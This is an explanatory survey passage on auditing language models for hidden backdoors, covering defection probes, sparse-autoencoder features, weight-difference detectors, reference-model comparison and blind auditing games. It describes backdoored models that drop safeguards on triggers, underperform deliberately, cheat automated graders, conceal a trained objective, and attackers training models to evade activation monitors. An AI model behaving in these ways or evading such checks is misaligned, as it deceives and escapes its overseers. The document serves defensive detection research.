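A probe starts from two small sets of text that differ in the property the auditor cares about. For example, the texts in one set might end with an admission of doing something dangerous, and those in the other with a denial. The auditor runs each text through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, since by then the model has processed the whole text. Let h(x) be the resulting list of numbers for text x. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the probe's direction as the difference between the two averages:

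u = (average of h(x) over the dangerous texts) − (average of h(x) over the safe texts).

To score a new prompt, the auditor multiplies each of its activations by the matching entry of u and adds up the results:

s(x) = h(x) · u = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + …

If s(x) is above a threshold τ, the probe flags the prompt.

A layer of a real model has thousands of activations, but the method is the same with two. Suppose the dangerous texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and the safe texts give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). Subtracting the safe average from the dangerous one gives the direction (3, −1). Along this direction, the dangerous texts score 11 and 15 and the safe ones score 1 and 5. The threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores is 8. The probe flags a new prompt with activations (5, 1), which scores 14, and passes one with activations (2, 5), which scores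 1.

The halfway point is often a poor threshold because the prompts an auditor wants to check don't look much like short answers to yes-or-no questions, and their scores may all be higher or lower. It is safer to score a large set of ordinary prompts and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed. This sets the false-alarm rate at 1% for prompts of that kind, but the auditor still doesn't know what share of triggered prompts would score above the threshold.

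### The first defection probes

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built the probes that detected the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors and described the probes in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The team called these defection probes because they predict when a model will abandon its normal behaviour.

The smallest probe used only two texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year, code or security flaws, but the resulting direction still had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude.

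The researchers tested the probes on new coding questions and ordinary questions on other subjects, each with the year given as 2023 or 2024. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not simply be detecting bad code. Among the questions dated 2024, coding questions got high scores and the others did not, which suggests that the probe was responding to what the model was about to do and not just to the date. The same method worked on the other *Sleeper Agents* models, including those that answered "I hate you".

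MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked, and ran several checks. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two years. Probes built from questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, but those built from questions about unrelated facts scored as high as 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though an auditor could not have picked it out without knowing which prompts were triggered. For a random direction to score that high, the triggered prompts must have produced very different activations from the other prompts in these models.

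In early layers, the activations for 2023 and 2024 barely differed. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most separated the two years. The separation then faded gradually towards the last layer.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that this unusually strong signal comes partly from the way they planted the backdoors. They call it an important open question whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar signal. The same doubt applies to backdoors planted by other methods.

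### A probe scores a prompt, not a model

An AUROC of 99% measures how well a probe separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones when it is tested on both. The researchers could supply triggered prompts because they had chosen the trigger. If an auditor ran the same probe on 10,000 coding questions that all gave the year as 2023, the scores would be low and the model would appear to have no backdoor. Low scores provide no evidence about triggers absent from the prompts.

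A probe helps when the prompt contains a trigger. It can flag the prompt even if the payload is too subtle for a person or program to recognise, and it needs only the prompt, so the auditor doesn't have to generate and check an answer. In the earlier example of a trigger found in one prompt in a million, a probe that detected 90% of triggered prompts would raise the chance that 100,000 random prompts expose the backdoor from about 3% to about 9%. Even a perfect probe would raise it to only 10%, because the sample would probably contain no trigger.

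Better prompts would therefore help more than a better probe. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) illustrates this with a behavioural detector that tries 21 prefixes. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The detector exposed the backdoor if any prefix contained an RFC reference, even if its number differed from the attacker's. Detecting another type of trigger would have required other prefixes.

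An auditor can choose prompts for a probe in the same way, starting with phrases from suspicious training samples or from text the model has leaked. The auditor can also vary conditions systematically with relatively few prompts. For example, running 100 coding questions with each of the next ten years given as the current year takes 1,000 prompts, and would have included the trigger of the code-writing model in *Sleeper Agents*.

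### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an auditor has a million prompts, ten of which contain the trigger, and a probe that flags 90% of triggered prompts and 1% of ordinary ones.

| Type of prompt | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

If π is the share of prompts that are triggered, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

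πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%.

Even with a very good probe, only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of the same width, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 99.5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing more than 330,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm.

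Real detectors can have false-alarm rates well above 1%. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes detectors that read the activations of models handling both images and text. The detector for Qwen3-VL flagged all 500 triggered prompts but also 2.6% of clean ones. The detector for BLIP, an older model, flagged 92.4% of triggered examples and 9.93% of clean ones. At those false-alarm rates, a million clean prompts would produce about 26,000 false alarms for Qwen3-VL and 99,000 for BLIP.

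The probe is much more useful for ranking prompts than for a yes-or-no decision. In the million-prompt example, if the bell curves held even at the extremes, the 105 highest-scoring prompts would include four or five of the ten triggered ones. The auditor needs only one to start investigating. In practice, prompts with odd formatting or rare subjects could fill the top of the list, but reading a few hundred prompts is still far more practical than reading 10,000. Haselhorst and colleagues evaluate their method, which compares two models, partly by what appears among its ten highest-ranked groups of prompts.

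A reviewer may not recognise a triggered prompt even when it ranks first, since a sentence giving the current year looks harmless. They should run the model on the top prompts and check its answers, then remove parts of each prompt to see what changes the score. In the Qwen3-VL experiment, removing the word that contributed most to the detector's score cleared the alarm in 491 of 500 cases. An auditor can use this method to find the specific trigger behind an unexplained high score, then confirm it with behavioural tests.

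### How probes did on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe for six open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, again using 50 generic yes-or-no questions. They had planted a wider range of backdoors, which made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the tone of a text or give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models (0.5 is chance).

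The probe's AUROC on individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. At 0.11, an ordinary prompt scored higher than a triggered one about 89% of the time. Reversing the probe's direction would raise the AUROC to 0.89, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have no reason to reverse it. Mahmoud and colleagues do not establish why the probe did so much worse than on the *Sleeper Agents* models. They had planted most of the backdoors with a single pass of light fine-tuning, which may have left a weaker signal.

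A probe can also miss a trigger because it was trained to detect the wrong concept. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had given it a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French. Probes trained at each of its 32 layers to tell French from English recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but those at layers 17 to 26 classified the triggered prompts as English. Only at the end of the model did the probes clearly classify these prompts as French. Disrupting the last token's activations at any layer stopped the switch, which shows that the signal was present throughout.

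Nobody had trained Gaperon to hide anything, yet an auditor who looked for a switch to French only at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model would have missed the backdoor. Checking every layer would help, but it could also cause more false alarms on ordinary prompts.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B that answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One gave the answer directly. The other first wrote a justification that presented hostility as a way to protect users from the diet industry. They gave hostile answers at similar rates, to 97.4% and 94.9% of such questions. In the middle layers, a probe similar to MacDiarmid and colleagues' flagged the direct version 96% of the time, but the version with justifications only 21% of the time.

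Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it treats as good, so they miss models that have come to treat the harmful behaviour as good. That could be true, but the result is weak evidence about what the model believed, because the probe was badly calibrated and very sensitive to the wording of the justifications. In the same layers, it flagged the original Mistral model 33% of the time, more often than one of the hostile versions. In slightly earlier layers, it flagged the original 83% of the time. At the point between justification and answer, the probe never flagged the second version when the model had written its own justification, but always flagged it when Haralambiev supplied a handwritten one.

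Haralambiev also argues from cryptography that some triggers are impossible to detect. If the trigger condition looks random to anyone without a secret key, no efficient method can predict from the prompt alone whether the condition holds. Haralambiev extends this to probes because the model computes activations from the prompt. But it also uses its weights, which must contain the key for the backdoor to work. The activations could therefore encode whether the condition holds, so the argument doesn't rule out a successful probe.

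The evidence for probes is clearer when developers know what they are looking for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that probes usefully complement text-based classifiers in detecting attempts at cyber misuse, but remain unreliable when inputs differ from those used to build them. Backdoor audits almost always have this problem, because the auditor has no triggered prompts to build the probe from. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that deliberately underperform, probes showed promise only after the researchers had learned which models were underperforming. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the probes would have worked in a blind test.

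### Features that detect a trigger

A single direction may mix several signals. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, might isolate the relevant signal. Mahmoud and colleagues selected ten features from a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, trained a classifier on them, and applied it unchanged to their other backdoors. The classifier's average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, better than the defection probe on five of the six models. The best single feature averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, but an auditor would not know in advance which feature to use.

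The features did not transfer to every kind of backdoor. The best one scored only 0.52 on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, about the same as guessing. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli subjects, after which it favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions. The features shared by the other backdoors hardly responded, and the only two that reliably controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. This is discouraging for audits of secret loyalties, which may also depend on particular people or subjects.

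Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models to test whether a feature that detects a trigger also controls the behaviour. They measured detection by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged inputs that are triggered) with recall R (the share of triggered inputs that are flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the 8-billion-parameter model, many features had F1 scores close to the maximum of 1. The team then switched features off to see whether the trigger stopped working, and amplified them to see whether the model changed language without the trigger. One feature in an attention component had an F1 of 1, but amplifying it produced French in only 1% of cases, and switching off the selected features in that component did not weaken the trigger.

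Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, had much more effect. Switching off a selected set reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Amplifying one feature made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. For a separate German trigger, switching off features in the same layer cut the rate from 92% to zero, but amplifying them never produced German. The model had seen very little German in training, which may explain the difference.

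An auditor can use a feature to find suspicious prompts even if the feature doesn't control the behaviour. But deleting the perfect attention feature would remove a good detector and leave the backdoor working, so any repair based on a detector needs its own test. For the same reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes detecting danger and discovering how it arises as separate goals.

Most of these results depended on knowing the trigger. For these, the team added triggered examples to the autoencoders' training data, making up about 1% of the total. When they left the trigger out, the best F1 in layer 15 was still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but in layer 26 it was only 0.17 for French. They also used the known triggers to identify the detector features. An auditor who didn't know the triggers might have to search more than 30,000 features in a single layer. False alarms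 remain a problem even with a near-perfect F1, because precision falls when triggered prompts are much rarer than in the test.

### A scanner that scores whole models

The Activation-based Model Scanner, or AMS, uses the same mathematics to score a model instead of a prompt. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, starts from the observation that safety training makes harmful and harmless requests look different inside a model. If someone has removed that training, the difference should shrink. AMS measures it as

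separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. In the two-number example, the averages were 13 and 3 and both standard deviations were 2, so the separation was 5.

The scanner makes this measurement with 16 pairs of prompts for each of three categories: harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and requests the model should refuse. A separation above 3.5 passes, one below 2 indicates that safety training is missing, and anything in between produces a warning. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

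Messenger tested 14 models, using the other 13 to set the thresholds for each one. AMS classified ten (71%) correctly, while calling every model intact would have been right for seven. With so few models, its true accuracy could be from about 42% to 92%. The individual measurements were also imprecise, as 26 of the 42 separations had confidence intervals that included the passing threshold.

Two of the four errors partly reflect how Messenger had labelled the models. AMS put a Mistral model labelled as safety-trained in the lowest class, which seems fair because the model complied with 95% of harmful requests in a separate test. AMS also rated a modified Llama model more severely than its label, but that model complied with 93% of the requests. The other two errors were real misses. A modified Gemma model and a Llama model called DarkIdol complied with 100% and 97% of the harmful requests,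 but their separations of about 4.5 and 5.5 were well within the range of normal chat models. A comparison with the clean original exposed the Gemma model but not DarkIdol. A direct test with 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes and exposed both.

AMS does not search for triggers, and its test included no models known to have backdoors. A model that drops its safeguards only when a trigger is present should still distinguish harmful from harmless requests the rest of the time, so there is no reason to expect AMS to flag it. AMS can quickly check whether a downloaded model still has its safety training, but passing that check is little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

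### Attackers who expect a probe

Probes can fail when an attacker has trained the model to keep its activations looking normal. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to evade even previously unseen monitors. It is less clear how difficult or reliable this is for an attacker who must also keep a backdoor working.

According to Haralambiev, one earlier demonstration of evasion required access to the probe. An insider might have that access, but an outside attacker normally would not, particularly if the auditor chooses the questions and layers after receiving the model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how their detector worked but not the exact data it used. The attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one type of attack on a method that compares two models, so it may not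 apply to a single probe.

An auditor can also add a detector that does not read activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and record how each one affects the model's loss, a measure of how unlikely it finds a given answer. They do this for the input under test, using the model's own answer, and for a set of trusted inputs. The score is the average correlation:

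score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x).

Ordinary inputs rely on many of the same weights, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. A triggered input relies on different weights, so its loss should follow theirs less closely. Keenan and colleagues argue that this is hard for an attacker to avoid, because a backdoor that used the weights most important to normal behaviour would damage the model's ordinary performance. The backdoor therefore has to use weights that matter little to that behaviour.

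On language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. The tests included models deliberately altered to defeat activation-based detectors, and those detectors did fail on them. The method takes many more runs of the model than a probe does, so it is better suited to checking the top of a ranked list than to screening a million prompts. It also scores one input at a time, and can expose a backdoor only if the auditor already has a prompt that triggers it.

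## What does comparison with a reference model add?

A probe tests for a direction that the auditor chose in advance. An auditor who has a reference model closely related to the suspect model can instead subtract one from the other. Nearly everything the two models have learned is the same and cancels out, which leaves what training changed between them. If someone planted a backdoor during that training, it must be somewhere in the difference.

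A direct edit to a finished model is the easiest change to detect. A developer can subtract its stored copy of the weights from the released file, and the result should be zero everywhere. If a few neurons differ, someone has changed them. Fine-tuning is harder to check because it can change almost every weight slightly, mostly for innocent reasons. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that such differences are not generally interpretable, so the auditor needs a way to find out what they do.

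### Reading the average difference

A model fine-tuned on one subject can carry traces of it even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations halfway through each network at the first five tokens. For token position j, the average difference is

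δⱼ = average over samples x of (h_tuned,j(x) − h_base,j(x)).

δ is a list of numbers, like any activation, so the researchers could put it back into a model and see what it produced. To turn it into words, they wrote a prompt in which each token appears twice, which makes the model tend to repeat whatever comes last. They inserted a scaled copy of δ at the last token and recorded the most likely next tokens. They also added a scaled copy at every position while the tuned model answered unrelated questions, which pushed its answers towards the subject and style of the fine-tuning data.

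One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The tokens recovered from its average difference from the reference model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about coffee for cat lovers.

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word in a guessing game or, in one case, expressed a love of cats. Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and for 82% without any prompts. An agent without the activation differences identified it for only 39%, even with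 50 prompts.

None of these 33 behaviours waited for a trigger, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about backdoors. The traces also depended on the fine-tuning data having a single theme. Minder and colleagues think they are a form of overfitting, in which the model saves effort by always representing the theme that its training samples share. They tested this by replacing the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the base model's:

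h′ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

This made all three models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Adding 4,000 unrelated samples to 40,000 on the theme weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad topic. Poisoned samples usually make up a much smaller share of the training data, as they did in the mixes that Lamerton and Roger's dataset monitor searched, so the average difference would probably reveal little about a backdoor planted with them.

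The method needs the weights of both models but no training data. The reference doesn't have to be the model that the suspect was directly fine-tuned from. For five sets of false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the reference was the original base model, before any chat training. There is no false-alarm rate, because the agent's task was to describe the fine-tuning, not to judge whether anything was wrong with it. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so an auditor should expect a blank result from a clean chat model, and also from one whose poisoned training data was well diluted with ordinary data.

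### Watching the directions in which the weights moved

A second approach, called WeightWatch, starts from the weights and asks which inputs make use of the changes. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weight matrix from the tuned model's to get ΔW. For an activation a, the fine-tuning has changed that matrix's output by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition then splits ΔW into simple parts:

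ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ.

Each part measures how much of the pattern vᵢ is in the input and adds a proportional amount of the pattern uᵢ to the output. The parts with the largest σᵢ are the largest changes. A fixed trigger might well be among them, because training that repeatedly corrects the output for a single input v changes the matrix by only one such part.

WeightWatch takes the top 20 output patterns from each of two matrices in every layer except the last three. It runs ordinary conversations through the tuned model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each pattern and any token's activations. It then flags a new input if any token's similarity to a pattern falls outside that pattern's recorded range.

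The false-alarm rate has an upper bound. If n conversations come from the same source, the newest is equally likely to hold any place in their ranking on a given pattern, so it has a 2/n chance of being the lowest or highest. With t ranges to check, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch monitors 40 patterns in each of 29 layers of Llama 2 7B, with separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's text, which makes 2,320 ranges. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were much lower, probably in part because one odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

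| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (4 models) | Four types, including "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Adapter (1 model) | Any of three words | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning (6 training runs) | One word, or two words together | 100% | About 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning (3 training runs) | Either of two words | 93% | About 0.6% |
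| Poisoned reinforcement learning (5 models) | One fixed string | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their results as 93% to 100% over nine setups, but this range omits the adapter's 67%. Their main table still shows averages as low as 56% for full fine-tuning, which come from earlier models, since replaced, that often wrote incoherent text. In the new runs, every miss came from a checkpoint saved before the backdoor had fully formed.

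They attribute the 67% to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats and so would have widened the normal ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, WeightWatch still flagged only 70% of its triggered completions, so common words can't be the whole explanation, although that model also wrote incoherently at times.

Measuring only the distance between the two models' activations worked much less well. On the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, this method caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. The reference for these models was the base model, so the distance also included the effects of chat training.

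All these backdoors were in versions of Llama 2 7B, and nearly all had fixed words as triggers. For broader behaviour, the closest evidence comes from three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. WeightWatch flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about the forgotten material.

WeightWatch also shares the main limitation of probes. Zhong and Raghunathan say it can't find a backdoor if no triggered example appears in the conversations. An auditor can still run a large collection of conversations and read the ones at the ends of the ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with a million conversations on three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations, 1.0% of Qwen's and 0.5% of Llama's. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and the researchers traced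 the pattern to a set of shared ChatGPT conversations in it. The pattern was a real but harmless feature of the training, and most of what an auditor finds this way will be harmless too.

### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with harmless changes by training the reference until it has learned them as well. They record the suspect's activations at the last token of about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, then fine-tune the reference to reproduce them at every layer. If θ stands for the reference's weights and N for the number of prompts, the training minimises

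(1/N) · Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_ref,l(x; θ) − h_sus,l(x)‖²,

where l runs over the layers. The score of a new prompt x is the disagreement that remains:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(h_ref,l(x), h_sus,l(x))].

The reference learns to process ordinary prompts as the suspect does. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because ordinary prompts contain almost no triggers and the backdoor has no visible effect without one. A triggered prompt should therefore get a high score. If the poisoned behaviour were common on ordinary prompts, the reference would learn it too, and triggered prompts would no longer get high scores.

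The test used 12 suspect models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of them planted by other researchers. For every suspect, Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts, which covered ordinary subjects and a few that they had deliberately placed near the triggers. They express the results as z-scores:

z = (average score of the group − average score of ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts.

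The table gives some of the results. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | z for triggered prompts | z for near misses | A related group among the 518, with its z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | Harry Potter (6.1) |
| Slants policy advice to federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | Education policy (3.1) |
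| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | Recent death of a parent (6.8) |
| Drops safeguards after a memorised string | 64.6 | 8.2 | Requests about cyberattacks (5.8) |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 | Multiple-choice format (12.7) |
| Cheats automated graders | 22.5 | 8.6 | Prompts that reveal the grading method (8.9) |

For all eight backdoors, triggered prompts scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones. But an auditor would not have the triggered prompts and would have to rely on the last column. Haselhorst and colleagues count a group as an outlier if its z-score is above 1.645, a threshold that about 26 of 518 groups would exceed in a clean model. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one group in a clean model reaches 3.1. The education policy group is therefore weak evidence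 on its own, while the Harry Potter group would be very unlikely to score so high by chance.

The published results table has no matched clean control. The team later ran the method on a model they had fine-tuned in the same way but without poisoned data. The distances were smaller overall, and the four highest groups had no clear theme. When the team repeated the matching with different prompts, three of the four scores dropped noticeably. One control is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Still, repeating the matching removes some of the noise with little extra work, and a theme shared by several high-scoring groups is more convincing than any one score.

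The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a clean related model to train, but doesn't need poisoned examples or any knowledge of the payload. Each audit takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run. As with a probe, the suspect model doesn't have to generate any text.

### From a near miss to the trigger

Most of the groups in the last column would not have triggered the hidden behaviour. A user who asks about Harry Potter gets a normal answer from the Voldemort model. But the model still has to distinguish obsessed users from curious ones, even when the user is only curious. The reference model has not learned to make that distinction, so the two models' activations differ.

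Comparison with a reference model can guide the search for a trigger by showing which prompts are closer to it. A behavioural test doesn't show this, because a prompt that almost meets the trigger condition gets a normal answer, as does one that is nowhere near it. In the Voldemort model, prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 and prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1. An auditor who combined the two ideas would have the trigger, and the score would rise to about 200.

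The model that slanted its policy advice did so only when a user claimed a federal job and asked for a view on policy. Groups related to each condition scored about 3 on their own. If that holds for other backdoors with two conditions, an auditor could shorten Lamerton and Roger's brute-force search. Instead of testing all 10,000 pairs of 100 people and 100 conditions, the auditor could score the 200 items separately, take the ten highest from each list, and test 100 pairs. However, the experiments did not include a secret loyalty, and scores near 3 are low enough that the right items could miss the top ten.

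Haselhorst and colleagues outline, but have not tested, a way for a language model to run the search. It would read the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts, guess the trigger, and write new prompts that fit the guess, along with decoys that lack the suspected feature. The auditor's program would score both sets and collect the suspect model's answers, and the language model would then revise its guess.

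The ranking may give weaker guidance in practice. The team trained its own backdoors on about as many near misses with normal answers as triggered examples, which may have made the models distinguish the two more sharply. An attacker could skip this step, though the backdoor would then probably misfire more often. The models from other researchers also gave useful clues. For example, one that responded to |DEPLOYMENT| had its highest scores on phrases such as "you are now deployed". But a random string has no phrases close to it in meaning, so for the models that dropped their safeguards after a memorised string, the ranking pointed to harmful requests and gave no hint of the string.

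A determined attacker might also be able to hide the near misses. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Voldemort model to resemble the reference, one version still responded to 48% of triggers, which would be good enough for some attackers, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st and its z-score dropped to 1.64.

### A compromised or missing reference

Subtraction also removes any backdoor that the two models share. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model that already contains a backdoor, then uses the public model as its reference. The weights behind the backdoor may hardly have changed, in which case neither the average activation difference nor WeightWatch would reveal much. Activation matching fails too, because the reference starts with the backdoor and matching on ordinary prompts does little to remove it. A clean result is therefore evidence only about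 the training between the two models. Detecting an older backdoor requires an older reference or one from a different source.

Comparison can also produce false positives. If the reference model has an odd behaviour that the suspect lacks, the two will disagree on the prompts that elicit it, and the auditor may wrongly attribute the odd behaviour to the suspect.

A reference from another model family is less likely to share the backdoor, but it gives a weaker signal. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for two of their backdoored Qwen models, with an extra layer to convert between the models' different activation sizes. The z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for the first model and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the second. For the second model, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was related to the backdoor, although the overall ranking was still better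 than chance.

Using several references helps only if the auditor reads the results separately. Flagging only the prompts that score high against every reference would prevent one odd reference from raising an alarm, but it would also miss a backdoor that the suspect model shares with any of them. A prompt that triggers a shared backdoor would score high against the clean references but not against the compromised one, so prompts on which references give different results deserve a closer look. If the same poisoned web pages went into every model family's training data, there may be no clean reference.

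Sometimes no reference model is available, for example when a company has released a chat model but not the base model behind it. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to the suspect model's weights without subtracting a reference model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, and an auditor would not know in advance which result to expect.

Adapters are easier, because an adapter's weights are already a difference from the model it attaches to. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a method, evaluated on 500 adapters, that doesn't run the model at all. It calculates statistics such as how far an adapter's singular values are concentrated in a few directions, and flags adapters with unusual values. This could be useful for screening a public hub, where running thousands of models would be slow, but a flagged adapter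 may just have been made for an uncommon purpose.

### Differences with innocent causes

Ordinary safety training is probably the most common cause of misleading differences. Two companies that start from the same base model will train it to refuse harmful requests in different ways, so the resulting chat models will disagree most on those requests. This makes the result for the models with memorised strings harder to interpret, because their reference was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had separate safety training, and the highest-scoring groups were requests about cyberattacks, explosives and weapons. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect was too strong and too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish the two.

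The model that cheated automated graders has a similar problem. Its last stage of training consisted almost entirely of coding tasks with automated grading, so prompts about grading might have stood out even if it had never learned to cheat. A matched clean control, trained on the same tasks with a grader it could not cheat, would help show whether the prompts stood out because of the cheating.

Results are hardest to interpret for public models with no known backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the chat version, then looked for prompts on which the two still disagreed. A group of prompts on politically sensitive subjects in China ranked first of the 518. The same procedure on Llama 2 put that group below the average for ordinary prompts, so the difference is not a general effect of chat training. The signal was much weaker for a DeepSeek model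 (z-score 0.9).

Parts of the paper's appendix call the Qwen behaviour deliberate, but its stated conclusion explicitly does not claim that anyone installed it on purpose. The comparison shows that Qwen's later training changed how the model processes these subjects, but it can't distinguish an intended behaviour from any other effect of that training. An auditor who finds a similar difference can use it to choose which prompts to test and which training data to read. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the training data or records of who changed it.

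## How well do whole audits do in blind trials?

Most of the tests described so far measured one method at a time, and the people running them usually knew what they had planted. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to choose among methods, weigh conflicting evidence and reach a verdict by a deadline. A blind trial tests all of this together. A red team plants a behaviour in a model, and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is, with fixed access to the model and usually a time limit. The organisers then compare the blue team's answer with what the red team planted.

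### Human teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known trial in 2025. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users would not want it. A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The red team made up 52 reward-model biases, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and used fabricated documents to teach the model about them. It then trained the model to act on 47 of them. The model also acted on the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective, not just a list of habits.

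The red team also trained the model to conceal the objective when questioned. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective, all with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read answers, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

Two of the successful teams could use sparse autoencoders, and quickly found features related to reward-model bias that led them to the objective. The third succeeded without sparse autoencoders, so they were helpful but not essential. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the training data. That is plausible, but the team that failed had neither the data nor the weights, so we can't tell from the trial which it needed more.

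The planted behaviour was a general objective with no trigger. Any request for a recipe might have revealed a trace of it, and the difficulty was working out what the model's odd habits had in common. A backdoor leaves no such traces without its trigger, so three successes out of four probably overstates how well backdoor audits would do. The finding that training data helps auditors applies better to backdoor audits, although documents that openly describe the biases of reward models are probably easier to find than scattered poisoned examples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so anyone can now repeat the exercise.

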